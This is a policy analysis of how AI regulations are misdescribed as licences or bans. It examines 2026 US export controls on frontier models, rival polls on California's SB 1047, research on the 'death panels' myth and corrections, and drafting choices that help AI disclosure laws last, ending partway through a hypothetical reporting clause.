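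Officials completed the framework at about the time the order required and discussed it with AI companies on August 4, but did not publish it. The Wall Street Journal described its contents, citing people familiar with them (Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). Only developers of closed American models with leading hacking abilities "would have to voluntarily submit" them for testing. That odd phrase fairly describes the companies' position, since executives told the newspaper that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone later found a safety problem.

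The framework exempts American companies' open-weight models. The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds, because a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, but it does limit the government's reach. The Journal expected the review to affect mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and thought Meta and SpaceX might not need to take part.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not released the framework's text, and it was still unreleased in mid-October. So nobody outside the government and the companies could check whether the framework was as voluntary as promised in the order.

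### Whether this is licensing in practice

The order, the letter, the request to OpenAI and the framework had different legal force, and people often discuss them as one policy.

| | Who needed approval | Consequence of refusing | Published standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, June 2 | Nobody | None | None, since the benchmark is classified |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 12 | Anthropic, before giving foreigners access | Civil or criminal penalties under export law | None for getting the controls lifted |
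| Request to OpenAI, late June | Nobody by law; OpenAI accepted government approval of its partners | None stated | None |
| Framework, August | Nobody by law, according to press reports | None stated, though executives see a risk | None, since the text is secret |

When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, his former AI adviser and now a critic, argued that it was really creating an involuntary system of licensing or preapproval. On June 26 he wrote that this analysis "has proven correct" (Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026)). His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

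Adam Conner makes a longer case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one. By his account, the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, so OpenAI's agreement was voluntary in name only. He worries most about abuse. Under secret rules, he writes, officials could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

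Conner repeated the charge in the legal publication Lawfare in October (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*), so his two articles count as one opinion. But an essay from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), which is on the political right, also describes "an ad hoc licensing regime". Ball, Conner and the AEI essay differ on how much regulation AI needs, which makes it less likely that they are all stretching the word "licensing" for the same political purpose. However, all three rely on the same few events.

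Conner goes too far when he calls the export controls "a stark contradiction" of the order and writes that the administration had promised never to have licensing. Section 3(c) made no such promise. He overstates the clause's scope to accuse the administration of breaking its word, though his mistake is partly excusable because the White House fact sheet also overstates it, to reassure developers.

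The administration denies that it licenses AI. When Trump signed the order, the White House posted that it was not overseeing AI models. In July an official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases, according to a copy of the story in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The administration presents its action against Anthropic as an emergency response to a specific flaw. It could also argue that the controls lasted only 18 days, that OpenAI agreed to its request, and that no law requires companies to submit their models.

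Lutnick undercut the denial when he announced Fable's return by writing that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. Two people familiar with the matter also told CNBC that the administration was now deciding who could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves.

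"Licensing" accurately described what happened to Anthropic's two models in June. Officials approved GPT-5.6's first users and then its general launch, which worked like a licence, but OpenAI had no known legal duty to accept this. The August framework is harder to classify. The clearest evidence would be how officials responded if a developer released a covered model without submitting it. The framework could fairly be called voluntary if they left the developer alone, but Conner would be right if they sent another export letter.

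### Misdescription or correct prediction

Anyone who wrote on June 2 that the order required a licence misdescribed it. The claim was still false on June 12, because the letter to Anthropic relied on export law and did not mention a duty under the order.

Ball, by contrast, knew that the order called the review voluntary but argued that it would not be voluntary in practice. His prediction about the order's effect was largely correct. Within four weeks, the government had told one leading developer that it needed a licence and had approved another's first customers.

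It is less clear whether the order caused these events. The Commerce Department already had its export powers and could have sent the same letter without the order. Amazon's report and the shock of Mythos are enough to explain why it acted. The order probably mattered more to OpenAI, which justified its limited preview as a bridge to the framework. Ball was right about where policy was going, but the order may have reflected that change as much as it caused it.

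Earlier critics had made similar predictions about milder rules, including Biden's 2023 order on reporting large training runs. Their general fear looks more reasonable now than it did in 2024, because in 2026 the US government took control of who could use new AI models, without a vote in Congress and soon after saying it was not imposing a licensing requirement.

But the reporting duty itself never grew into the licence those critics had expected. Trump had revoked Biden's order almost 17 months before the letter to Anthropic, and the administration then acted through a 2018 export statute that did not depend on an AI reporting rule. Repealing the reporting duty therefore did not protect developers from licensing. By late June, the new vetting plans had some people in the industry "yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond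 to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

The events also don't vindicate Horowitz's description of Biden's order as a limit on model size. In 2026 officials restricted who could use Fable and Mythos, not how much computation Anthropic could use for training.

A disclaimer like section 3(c) does little to help supporters of a mild AI law answer critics who predict that the law will lead to licensing. Those critics will want to know what other powers the government has over the same companies, and whether officials have been willing to use them.

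Critics should in turn say how and when they expect a rule to harden. Ball's forecast could be checked within weeks. A 2025 warning that California's SB 53 would become a permit system within three years can be checked in 2028 by seeing whether the Legislature has required approval before release. A warning with no date or mechanism can't be proved wrong, so it deserves little credit if some other licensing scheme appears later.

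Attitudes to licensing can also depend on who would issue the licence. In March 2026, Sacks endorsed Andreessen's account of the Biden administration's plans to control AI, and three months later he defended the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic.

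## What surveys and experiments show about misdescribed laws

Amendments and veto messages can show whether a misdescription reached the people who decided a rule's fate. Researchers need surveys and experiments to find out whether it changed public opinion, and the results depend heavily on how they word the questions. In two polls taken days apart in August 2024, one found that Californians supported SB 1047 by 65% to 25%, and the other found that they opposed it by 46% to 28%.

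The best evidence on how long false beliefs last and whether corrections work comes from American health care, where pollsters asked about one false claim for more than a decade.

### The rival polls on SB 1047

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, polled 1,000 Californians on July 9, 2024. The main question in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described a bill that would make companies test advanced AI for safety, and make them liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken "appropriate precautions". It then gave each side's arguments, including the opponents' complaint that the bill was red tape that would push companies out of California. Of those polled, 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it. When the institute polled another 1,000 voters on August 4 and 5, support was 65%.

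From August 9 to 12, the polling firm Bold Decision put a very different question to 1,005 likely voters. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full wording. The firm first told people that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. It then said that SB 1047 would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", and that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't implement "orders from state bureaucrats". The firm gave no argument for the bill, and only 28% of respondents supported it.

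Rosenblatt's memo names no client, but The American Prospect treated the poll as the California Chamber of Commerce's own. The Chamber promoted the result to Politico's California newsletter just before the final votes, at first without publishing the full poll results. The Chamber told the Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill.

That defence is partly right. The bill's text at that date created a new agency, and fines could reach tens of millions of dollars. But the bill covered very few small start-ups, and the fines were for breaking its safety duties, not for disobeying officials' orders. Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

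The AI Policy Institute's question was fairer, but it also made the bill look better by leaving out the new agency, the perjury clause and the fines for violations that had hurt nobody.

In September the AI Policy Institute wrote a new poll with Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center and a sceptic of AI regulation. The question listed the final bill's safety protocols, audits, compliance certificates, new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General, followed by arguments from both sides. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* presents the result without naming a funder.

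| | AI Policy Institute, July | Bold Decision, August | AI Policy Institute with Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| People asked | 1,000 Californians | 1,005 likely voters | 1,018 likely voters |
| Main features described | Safety tests and liability for catastrophes | A new agency and fines on start-ups | Protocols, audits, certificates, a board and state lawsuits |
| Arguments given | Both sides | Opponents only | Both sides |
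| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |
| Neutral or unsure | 22% | 26% | About 13% |

Opinion can't have shifted by 37 points in the few days between the two August polls, so the questions must account for most of the gap. But the polls do not show how much of it came from misdescription. Bold Decision also left out the bill's purpose, gave one side's arguments, began with a forecast of millions of jobs, and put the agency first. In the July poll, the agency was the least popular of eight parts of the bill, with 53% support, compared with 74% for safety measures. Even an accurate question about the agency alone would probably have found less support.

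The joint poll is the best guide to how voters responded to an accurate description of the bill. It listed more duties, and stricter ones, than the July poll, but support was about the same. Support was weaker in later questions. After hearing more arguments, 54% sided with the bill's supporters, and 48% did so after hearing which public figures were on each side.

Groups backing the bill also paid for polls, which found the highest support. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor, commissioned one in May. *California Likely Voter Survey* reports that 77% of all voters surveyed supported the proposal, including 55% who supported it strongly. Another co-sponsor commissioned a national survey in September, announced in Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

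Respondents probably formed many of these opinions during the survey. In July, 22% were unsure whether they supported the bill, but 38% were unsure whether their legislators should vote for it. People who have just learned of a bill from a pollster's description have little else to base an opinion on.

### Wording tests on other AI rules

Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing how descriptions of an AI rule's legal force affect support for it, so the evidence is indirect. Such an experiment would describe one rule in several ways to randomly chosen groups. For example, an imaginary Model Notice Act requires developers to report any training run above 10^26 FLOP. A researcher could tell 1,000 people that developers must notify the state, another 1,000 that they need a licence, and a third 1,000 that the Act bans larger models. If support differed by more than about four points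 between two groups, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

The closest evidence is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026. The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% for federal national-security tests of leading models to 78% for compulsory safety standards when the alternative was no regulation. Voters preferred a formal review "like new drugs", which is close to a licence, to a lighter approach by 68% to 20%. They preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

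The survey also offered a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe. Respondents preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%, but preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Similarly, 57% chose to ban a local data centre when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, compared with 38% when the alternative came with safety rules.

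On these figures, calling a disclosure law a ban would not necessarily turn voters against it. Voters who think the only alternative is no regulation might like the law better if it were called a ban. The label could reduce support more among voters who think milder rules are available, so it would be most effective against mild laws.

The institute wants regulation and chose the questions, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. But other surveys also found support for regulation. In 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a university research centre, found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it was proved safe. According to GBH (2026),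 respondents to a Massachusetts poll generally supported duties much like those in SB 53, including 24-hour reports of urgent safety problems and fines of up to $1 million per violation.

Stronger evidence on what people want from AI rules comes from a randomised experiment in seven countries. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals and asked which they preferred. They randomly and independently varied whether each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether it was national or international. This let them work out how much each feature affected people's choices.

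Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those aimed at innovation. The other two features had about a quarter of that effect. The results suggest that a critic can do more harm to a rule by persuading people that it sacrifices innovation for no gain in safety than by attacking it as government control. However, the proposals described regulation only in general terms, without specifying whether companies would have to report, get permission or stop, so the results don't measure the effect of the word "ban".

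Messages about AI itself can also change support for rules. In an online experiment with 2,142 Americans, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that support for regulation fell among people who read positive messages about AI's effects on the environment, although the messages were not about any law. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages with 1,063 people and found that those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about human extinction the least. Bold Decision's opening lines about millions of new jobs may therefore have lowered support for SB 1047 before respondents read anything about the bill.

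### How long the "death panels" claim lasted

In 2009 a bill in the House of Representatives would have let Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, pay doctors to discuss end-of-life care with patients. The consultations would have been optional, and Medicare would have covered one every five years, or more if a patient became seriously ill.

*Why the “Death Panel” Myth Wouldn’t Die* (Nyhan, 2010) traces how the myth spread. On July 16 Betsy McCaughey, a former lieutenant governor of New York, said on the radio that the sessions would be compulsory under the bill and would tell patients "how to end their life sooner". Talk-show hosts and Republican members of Congress repeated the claim. On August 7 Sarah Palin, the 2008 Republican vice-presidential candidate, wrote that her parents or her baby might have to stand before a "death panel" of bureaucrats. Television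 news mentioned the phrase more than 154 times in the next ten days.

Palin's claim misdescribed the bill, because no clause created a panel to judge whether individuals deserved care. She could reasonably have predicted that cutting health costs would lead to stricter rationing, and Nyhan accepted that it might.

The death panel claim spread fast. A week later, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,003 adults and found that 86% had heard of death panels. Of those, 30% believed the legislation would create them, or about 26% of all adults. The health research organisation KFF, then the Kaiser Family Foundation, kept asking about death panels after the Affordable Care Act became law in 2010. *What “Death Panels” Can Teach Us About Health Misinformation* (Altman, 2024), by KFF's president, contains most of the later figures. HuffPost reported a 2016 Public Policy Polling survey that an author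 commissioned while writing a book about political lies.

| Date | Pollster | Believed the claim |
|---|---|---|
| August 2009 | Pew | 30% of those who had heard it |
| September 2009 | CNN | 41% |
| 2010 | Kaiser | 41% |
| March 2012 | Kaiser | 36% |
| 2014 | Kaiser | 41% |
| 2016 | Public Policy Polling | 29% |
| 2019 | Kaiser | 38% |
| 2023 | KFF | 8%, with 70% unsure |

CNN asked whether patients would die because government panels stopped them from getting treatment. Kaiser's milder 2012 question asked only whether the law would let a panel "make decisions about end-of-life care". Differences between the two pollsters' results therefore mean little, but Kaiser's own figures barely changed over nine years.

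Altman links the fall by 2023 to the law's growing popularity and to President Obama being in the news less. The drop from 38% to 8% in four years is so large that a change in the answer options might also have contributed. Even if it didn't, most people had become unsure rather than learned that the claim was false.

Congress dropped the consultation payment from the bill because of the claim, according to the medical journal publisher AJMC. The Obama administration later put the payment in a Medicare regulation, withdrew it in 2011, and finally adopted it, effective 2016. In a September 2015 Kaiser poll that described the idea plainly, 81% of Americans said Medicare should cover such discussions, as California Healthline's *Poll* reported.

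But the health law itself passed, and it's hard to find a lasting effect on public support for it. Nyhan saw no obvious change in support for Obama's plan while the claim was most prominent. Only 20% of believers backed the plan, compared with 72% of everyone else, but people who already disliked the plan were more willing to believe bad things about it. Medical Xpress' *Influence of politics has not waned in opinions about ACA* (2020) describes a review of 102 polls from 2010 to 2019. There were only two lasting changes in opinion of the law in those years. Support fell after technical failures when people first tried to enrol, and rose when Republicans tried to repeal the law.

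The law thus lost one provision because of the claim but otherwise survived. SB 1047 lost its perjury clause in the same way, but the governor then vetoed the bill for other reasons.

Nyhan also found that misinformed people were often confident. He estimated that a typical Republican who claimed to know at least a good amount about Obama's plan had an 84% chance of believing in death panels, against 73% for one who claimed to know less. For a comparable Democrat, the chance fell from 36% to 15% as claimed knowledge rose. Telling people to learn more about a law may not help if they learn from those who misdescribe it.

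### Whether corrections work

In March 2011, Nyhan, Reifler and Ubel showed 948 people a realistic news article about Palin's claim (*The Hazards of Correcting Myths about Health Care Reform*, 2013). Half of them, chosen at random, also saw a paragraph in which non-partisan experts explained that she was wrong. The researchers then asked them all whether they agreed that Obama's original proposal would have created panels with the power to deny care to individual elderly patients. Of those who hadn't seen the correction, 36% agreed.

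The correction's effect depended on how warmly people rated Palin from 0 to 100 and how many of five questions about politics they could answer. Among people who knew little about politics and felt neutral or warm towards her, it reduced both belief in death panels and strong opposition to the health law. Among people who knew a lot, it worked on those who disliked her but made her warmest admirers more likely to believe the claim and to oppose the law strongly.

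The researchers attributed this to motivated reasoning, in which people accept claims that suit their existing views and resist those that don't. Knowledgeable people can be better at resisting unwelcome claims because they can think of more counterarguments.

The well-known backfire result rests on a small group. Only 19% of the sample, about 180 people, answered four or five of the political questions correctly. Far fewer also rated Palin above 79, the level above which the statistical model showed the correction increasing belief. The correction increased opposition to the law only among those who rated her above 89. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that backfired. A supporter of an AI law therefore has little reason to fear that an accurate correction will backfire with most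 readers.

The source of a correction can matter too. For *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017), the political scientist Adam Berinsky ran experiments on rumours about the health law, including death panels. He found that a correction from an unlikely source, such as a Republican rejecting a rumour that hurt Democrats, could make people of either party more willing to reject the rumour. He also found that merely repeating a rumour could strengthen it, because familiar claims are easier to believe.

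Nyhan had already written in the Columbia Journalism Review praising an ABC report for relying on opponents of the health law who admitted that the death panel claim was false. Similarly, in the SB 1047 debate, once Andreessen Horowitz had conceded the point about perjury, anyone correcting the claim that developers could go to jail for honest mistakes could have quoted the firm, a leading opponent of the bill, instead of the bill's author.

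Correcting a false belief does not always change people's opinion of a policy. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019), by Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin, reports seven experiments conducted over 11 years. Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in the country. When the researchers gave participants the right number, their estimates improved, but their attitudes to immigration hardly changed. Those attitudes may have led them to overestimate the number in the first place, rather than the reverse.

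In the death panels experiment, by contrast, the correction softened some people's opposition to the law. This may be because a panel that denies care to the elderly would be a good reason to oppose a law, while few people base their view of immigration on an exact percentage. A false claim that an AI bill would imprison programmers is more like the death panels claim. Correcting it might reassure someone who opposed the bill for that reason, but it would not reassure a company that opposed the bill because of the liability.

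### Voters, legislators and donors

Far fewer people have heard of SB 1047 or section 4.2 of Biden's order than had heard of death panels. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reviews research that found limited public knowledge of the AI Act even in Europe. Most voters are therefore probably uninformed about AI rules, rather than confidently misinformed as many Republicans were about Obama's health plan. That should make false beliefs easier to correct.

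Party loyalty is also a weaker obstacle so far. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey, Democrats and Republicans were within about six points of each other on the main safety measures. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology did not affect which kinds of AI regulation people preferred. That could change if one party adopts a misdescription into its platform, as happened with death panels.

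But the public doesn't vote on AI bills, and its support did not save SB 1047. A poll co-written by a critic found 62% in favour of the bill two weeks before Newsom vetoed it. In the July poll, 47% said a legislator's support for the bill would not affect their vote, while 38% said it would make them more likely to vote for that legislator and 16% less likely. A governor could conclude from those numbers that a veto carried little risk.

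Interest groups often use polls to influence politicians. The Chamber's poll appeared in a newsletter for political insiders as the Assembly prepared to vote. Supporters of regulation also use polls this way. In June 2026 The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, released a poll in which 56% of Representative Jay Obernolte's constituents opposed what the group called his efforts to weaken California's AI laws. A legislator who sees only the headline percentage can be misled about both public opinion and the bill.

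Legislators may also give up a provision because they expect others to misdescribe it, even if they don't believe the misdescription themselves. Michael Cannon of the libertarian Cato Institute told National Journal that any proposal resembling rationing would have "people screaming about death panels and it's not going to go anywhere". Medicare did not start paying for the consultations until 2016, although doctors' and seniors' groups had long supported the change. Politicians could have avoided it in the meantime simply because they feared another round of advertisements.

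None of these experiments tested legislators, their staff or major donors, who may respond differently from ordinary respondents. Legislators have staff to read a bill and lobbyists to explain it, so a false claim about it may be less likely to fool them, but it may still give them a convenient reason to vote no. Donors may have strong views and money at stake, and people resist corrections most under those conditions. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than others did, though few of them would have been politicians or major donors.

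Researchers could study legislators more directly by asking their staff, before and after a lobbying campaign, what a bill requires, then comparing the answers with the bill's text and the legislators' votes. Without that comparison, a poll showing that voters misunderstand an AI law is weak evidence of why the law passed or failed.

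## Drafting and communication choices that help a rule last

Legislators can't stop people from misdescribing a law, but they can make false descriptions harder to quote and easier to refute, and they can choose a legal form that is harder to undo. Most research on durability (how far a rule keeps its content and effect after enactment) concerns older subjects such as taxes and health insurance. Little of it deals with misdescription, but it does show how often laws and orders change for ordinary political reasons.

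### Why laws and orders survive

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik traced what happened to major American reforms after they passed, in fields including taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation, emissions trading and welfare. He found that the reforms that lasted had broken up the old arrangement of interests around a policy. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, he said that durable policies give some groups a stake in keeping them and lead businesses or consumers to make investments that are costly to reverse. They also tend to divide their opponents.

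Patashnik expected trouble for policies that have scattered beneficiaries and impose large, immediate losses on a small group. A reporting duty for frontier developers partly fits, since everyone might benefit a little while a few companies pay, but the cost is small compared with what those companies spend on training. He also put little weight on polls from the time a law passes, because interest groups follow policy details and most voters don't.

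For figures on survival, Patashnik cited a study of federal programmes by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4–5% chance of "mutating or dying", as he put it, and a 1% chance of outright termination. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of at least one such change within ten years is:

At 4% a year: 1 − 0.96^10 ≈ 34%

At 5% a year: 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

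Programmes that survived their first decade were much more likely to continue unaltered. These figures apply only loosely to AI disclosure laws, which are not spending programmes, but they suggest that legislators fairly often change young laws, whether or not anyone has misdescribed them.

Evidence on whether bipartisan support helps a law last is mixed. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), Maltzman and Shipan studied when Congress amended significant laws and found that those made by diverse coalitions were less durable than those made by strong, unified ones. According to a summary of their project on Grantome, a database of research grants, Congress was also quicker to amend laws passed under divided government, when different parties control the presidency and Congress. But Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, cited by Patashnik, found that Congress was more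 likely to repeal a law backed by the whole majority party than one backed by half of each party.

The findings are compatible because amending a law is different from repealing it. A compromise may need frequent amendments but have fewer opponents who want it repealed. That would be a reasonable trade-off for an AI law, since its definitions will need updating anyway.

Executive orders are easier to cancel. *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017) analysed every order that a president revoked between 1937 and 2013, and found that an order's survival depended on its own features and the political climate afterwards. Orders issued during conflict between the branches of government lasted longer, which Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* linked to better drafting and wider agreement. *Between Two Fires*, a study of how presidents change earlier orders, found that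 they altered half of those issued between 1949 and 2013 and revoked 31%. New presidents often start revoking orders early in their terms. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, and Donald Trump revoked 11 of Barack Obama's in 2017.

Some orders have effects that outlast them. When Obama made police forces return certain military equipment in 2015, officials scrapped much of it, so Trump's revocation two years later could not bring it back. By contrast, companies can stop sending reports the day a president cancels a reporting duty.

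### Legal form, penalties and coverage

The choice between a statute and an executive order matters because repealing a statute takes a vote. A statute can also let only the legislature change a compute threshold, as SB 53 does. Its requirements may also be easier to identify than those of an executive order. Good Authority's *Good to know executive orders and their cousins* reports that over the past 15 years a growing share of the text of executive orders has resembled a press release and had no legal effect.

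Legislation takes time and may not pass. It also gives opponents months of hearings in which to misdescribe a bill, as they did with SB 1047. Executive action can sometimes last if it strengthens the groups that benefit from it, according to *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a theoretical study of presidential power. Biden's reporting duty had little chance to strengthen such groups, since Trump cancelled it before the quarterly reports began.

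A state statute could also be preempted by federal law. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that New York's new AI office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports. A company could then file one report instead of two, which weakens the argument that state laws create a patchwork of rules. But the state would then depend on the quality of the federal rule.

Civil penalties prevent the claim that developers could go to jail for honest mistakes. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act relies on civil penalties, which only the attorney general can seek. Courts can also order a company to comply. California's SB 53 goes further by exempting false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, a late change recorded by the California State Assembly. Such an exemption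 makes cases harder to win, and civil fines can be too small to matter. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that has just reached SB 53's $500 million threshold. The best evidence for using civil penalties is SB 1047, whose critics had no prison clause to quote after legislators removed the perjury provision.

A revenue floor is the clearest answer to the claim that a law covers start-ups. Most people don't know whether a start-up could reach a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but anyone can understand $500 million in revenue. New York's legislators originally combined the compute threshold with a minimum training cost of $100 million, as MultiState explains, and later agreed to use revenue instead.

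That change left a gap. The original test would have fully covered a laboratory that raised $2 billion from investors, spent $300 million training a model and earned $40 million, but the new one exempts it from the heavier duties. California's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that first passes $500 million in 2027 would also be exempt from those duties until 2028. California narrowed the gap by requiring every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish basic facts about its models, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

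Legislators can also write existing company practice into law. Opponents cannot easily argue that a duty is impossible, or that it would end AI development, if the leading developers already perform it. SB 53, for example, built on the safety policies and system cards that companies already published, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. But such a law may change very little. It also creates less of the lock-in that Patashnik describes, because a company that spent nothing to comply has no investment to lose if the law disappears. That company may still benefit from the law if it forces less careful competitors to do the same work.

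### Wording, timing and allies

If a law states that developers need no approval, supporters can quote it against the claim that a reporting duty is a licence. The statement should cover both training and release, and say that a developer need not wait for a reply. Its value depends on its scope, as the narrow disclaimer in Trump's June 2026 order showed, and a state legislature can't promise how federal officials will use their own powers. Legislators who later want to add a licence will also have to explain why they changed their minds. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a statement changes how people describe a law.

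Definitions help when readers could take an ordinary word to mean something much stronger than the drafters intended. "Shutdown" in SB 1047 is the best example, since legislators needed several attempts to limit it to models "controlled by a developer". Including that phrase from the start might have prevented months of argument about open-weight models. But every definition makes a law longer and harder to explain.

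The Affordable Care Act's drafters built on a complicated system of private and public insurance to avoid alarming people who already had coverage. The legal scholar Gabriel Scheffler (2024) argues that the resulting complexity made the law's benefits hard to explain and left it open to misrepresentation. A drafter should therefore ask whether a plainer word would do before defining a difficult one.

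A later start date answers the complaint that companies won't have time to comply, and it lets officials publish forms and guidance first. But it also gives opponents time to act in the years when laws are most vulnerable. The health law's main benefits arrived three or four years after it passed, while some of its costs were visible much sooner, and Patashnik thinks this hurt it politically. Congress repealed the law's long-term care insurance scheme before it began, after the Obama administration judged it financially unsustainable. Colorado's 2024 AI Act was also repealed before it took effect.

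Those cases are a reason to keep the delay short and give the public an early benefit. A legislature could, for example, protect whistleblowers immediately and start the reporting duty six months later. It could also require the state to publish its first summary of incidents within a year, so that voters and journalists see some use in the law before anyone tries to repeal it.

It also matters who will defend the law. Fung, Graham and Weil's *The Political Economy of Transparency* (2002) compares six American disclosure systems to explain why some improve over time while others turn into costly paperwork. The systems covered company finances, mortgage lending, food labels, toxic pollution, labour unions and medical mistakes. They did better when people benefited substantially from the information, when outside organisations pressed for improvements, and when some of the companies or bodies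 that had to disclose had reasons to support disclosure.

AI disclosure rules could find defenders of each kind. Insurers could use incident reports to set prices, business customers could compare safety frameworks before choosing a model, and independent evaluators could build their work on both. Legislators could help by requiring companies to publish in a standard format. SB 53 lets companies organise their frameworks as they like, so an insurer would have to read each one separately.

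Winning over the companies is riskier. Scheffler notes that concessions to interest groups can make a law look like favouritism, and the groups may not keep their side of the bargain. If the largest developers help write an AI law, critics will accuse it of protecting them from competition, even if its text does not.

### Explaining the rule

California prints an official summary, the Legislative Counsel's Digest, with each bill. It is accurate but not much use to ordinary readers. The digest of SB 53, as reproduced by GovBuddy, opens with a sentence of nearly 90 words about a different law, on training data. A better summary would fit on one page and state who must do what, by when, what happens if they don't, and whether anyone needs permission.

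In the 1990s the US Securities and Exchange Commission required companies to write investment prospectuses in short, clear sentences without technical vocabulary. Fung and colleagues describe this as one of the improvements that came with the growth of individual investing. The requirement applied to companies' disclosures rather than to laws, so it is only indirect evidence that a plain summary of an AI rule would reduce misdescription.

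An official summary, updated by legislators with every amendment, could help even specialists avoid misdescribing a bill. ZwillGen, a law firm, describes SB 53's critical safety incidents as including model behaviour that "materially risks" death, serious injury or loss of control. That makes the duty sound too broad, because under the enacted text a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The description better fits the bill as it stood before late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

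A careless summary can do more harm than no summary, as the White House fact sheet on the June 2026 order showed. The people who draft a law should check its summary against the text line by line.

Sponsors also need to correct errors early, because a vivid claim can reach most of the public within days. The correction should open with what the law requires, since repeating a rumour can strengthen it. It should also give the date of the text it describes. Sending known critics a dated list of changes after each amendment would have taken SB 1047's sponsors very little effort, and might have kept the AI Alliance from attacking clauses that legislators had already deleted. Sponsors can also misdescribe a bill themselves, as Wiener did when he sometimes claimed more in his letters than the bill's text supported.

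Experiments on the health law found that a correction can be more persuasive when it comes from someone who would rather not make it. A sponsor could ask a critic to confirm a single fact, such as that the bill creates no crime, without asking for support. Critics who want to stay credible have some reason to agree. An endorsement is harder to get, because an opponent will usually want amendments in return. Allies in the other party may also help the law survive a change of government, if Ragusa and Birkhead are right about repeal. Such allies don't guarantee success, as the failure of Utah's Republican-sponsored bill showed.

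### Redrafting a reporting clause

Suppose the authors of the imaginary Model Notice Act began with this clause:

> No person may conduct a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP unless that person has reported the run to the Office in the manner the Office requires. Failure to report accurately is a misdemeanour.

The drafters wanted a simple notice requirement. But a critic could quote the first ten words of the rule and appear to have found a cap: "No person shall conduct a training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP". That would misdescribe the rule, because the rest of the sentence allows a run of any size if the developer reports it. Few people who saw the quotation would look for the rest.

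The claim that the clause creates a licence is harder to dismiss, because a developer must report before it trains, in whatever manner the Office requires. If the Office took four months to publish a form, or rejected a report as incomplete, the developer could not lawfully start training. The clause therefore gives the Office a power to hold up training, though its drafters didn't intend this.

An engineer who estimated a run at 1.2×10^26 operations would commit a crime if it ended at 1.3×10^26, because the clause doesn't require any intent to mislead. Critics would be right to say that developers could be prosecuted for an honest mistake.

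"No person" also makes the clause sound as if it covers students and two-person start-ups. Very few of them could afford a run of that size, so the clause would place little real burden on them. But the drafters would have to explain the price of computing every time somebody raised the objection.

A second draft deals with all four problems:

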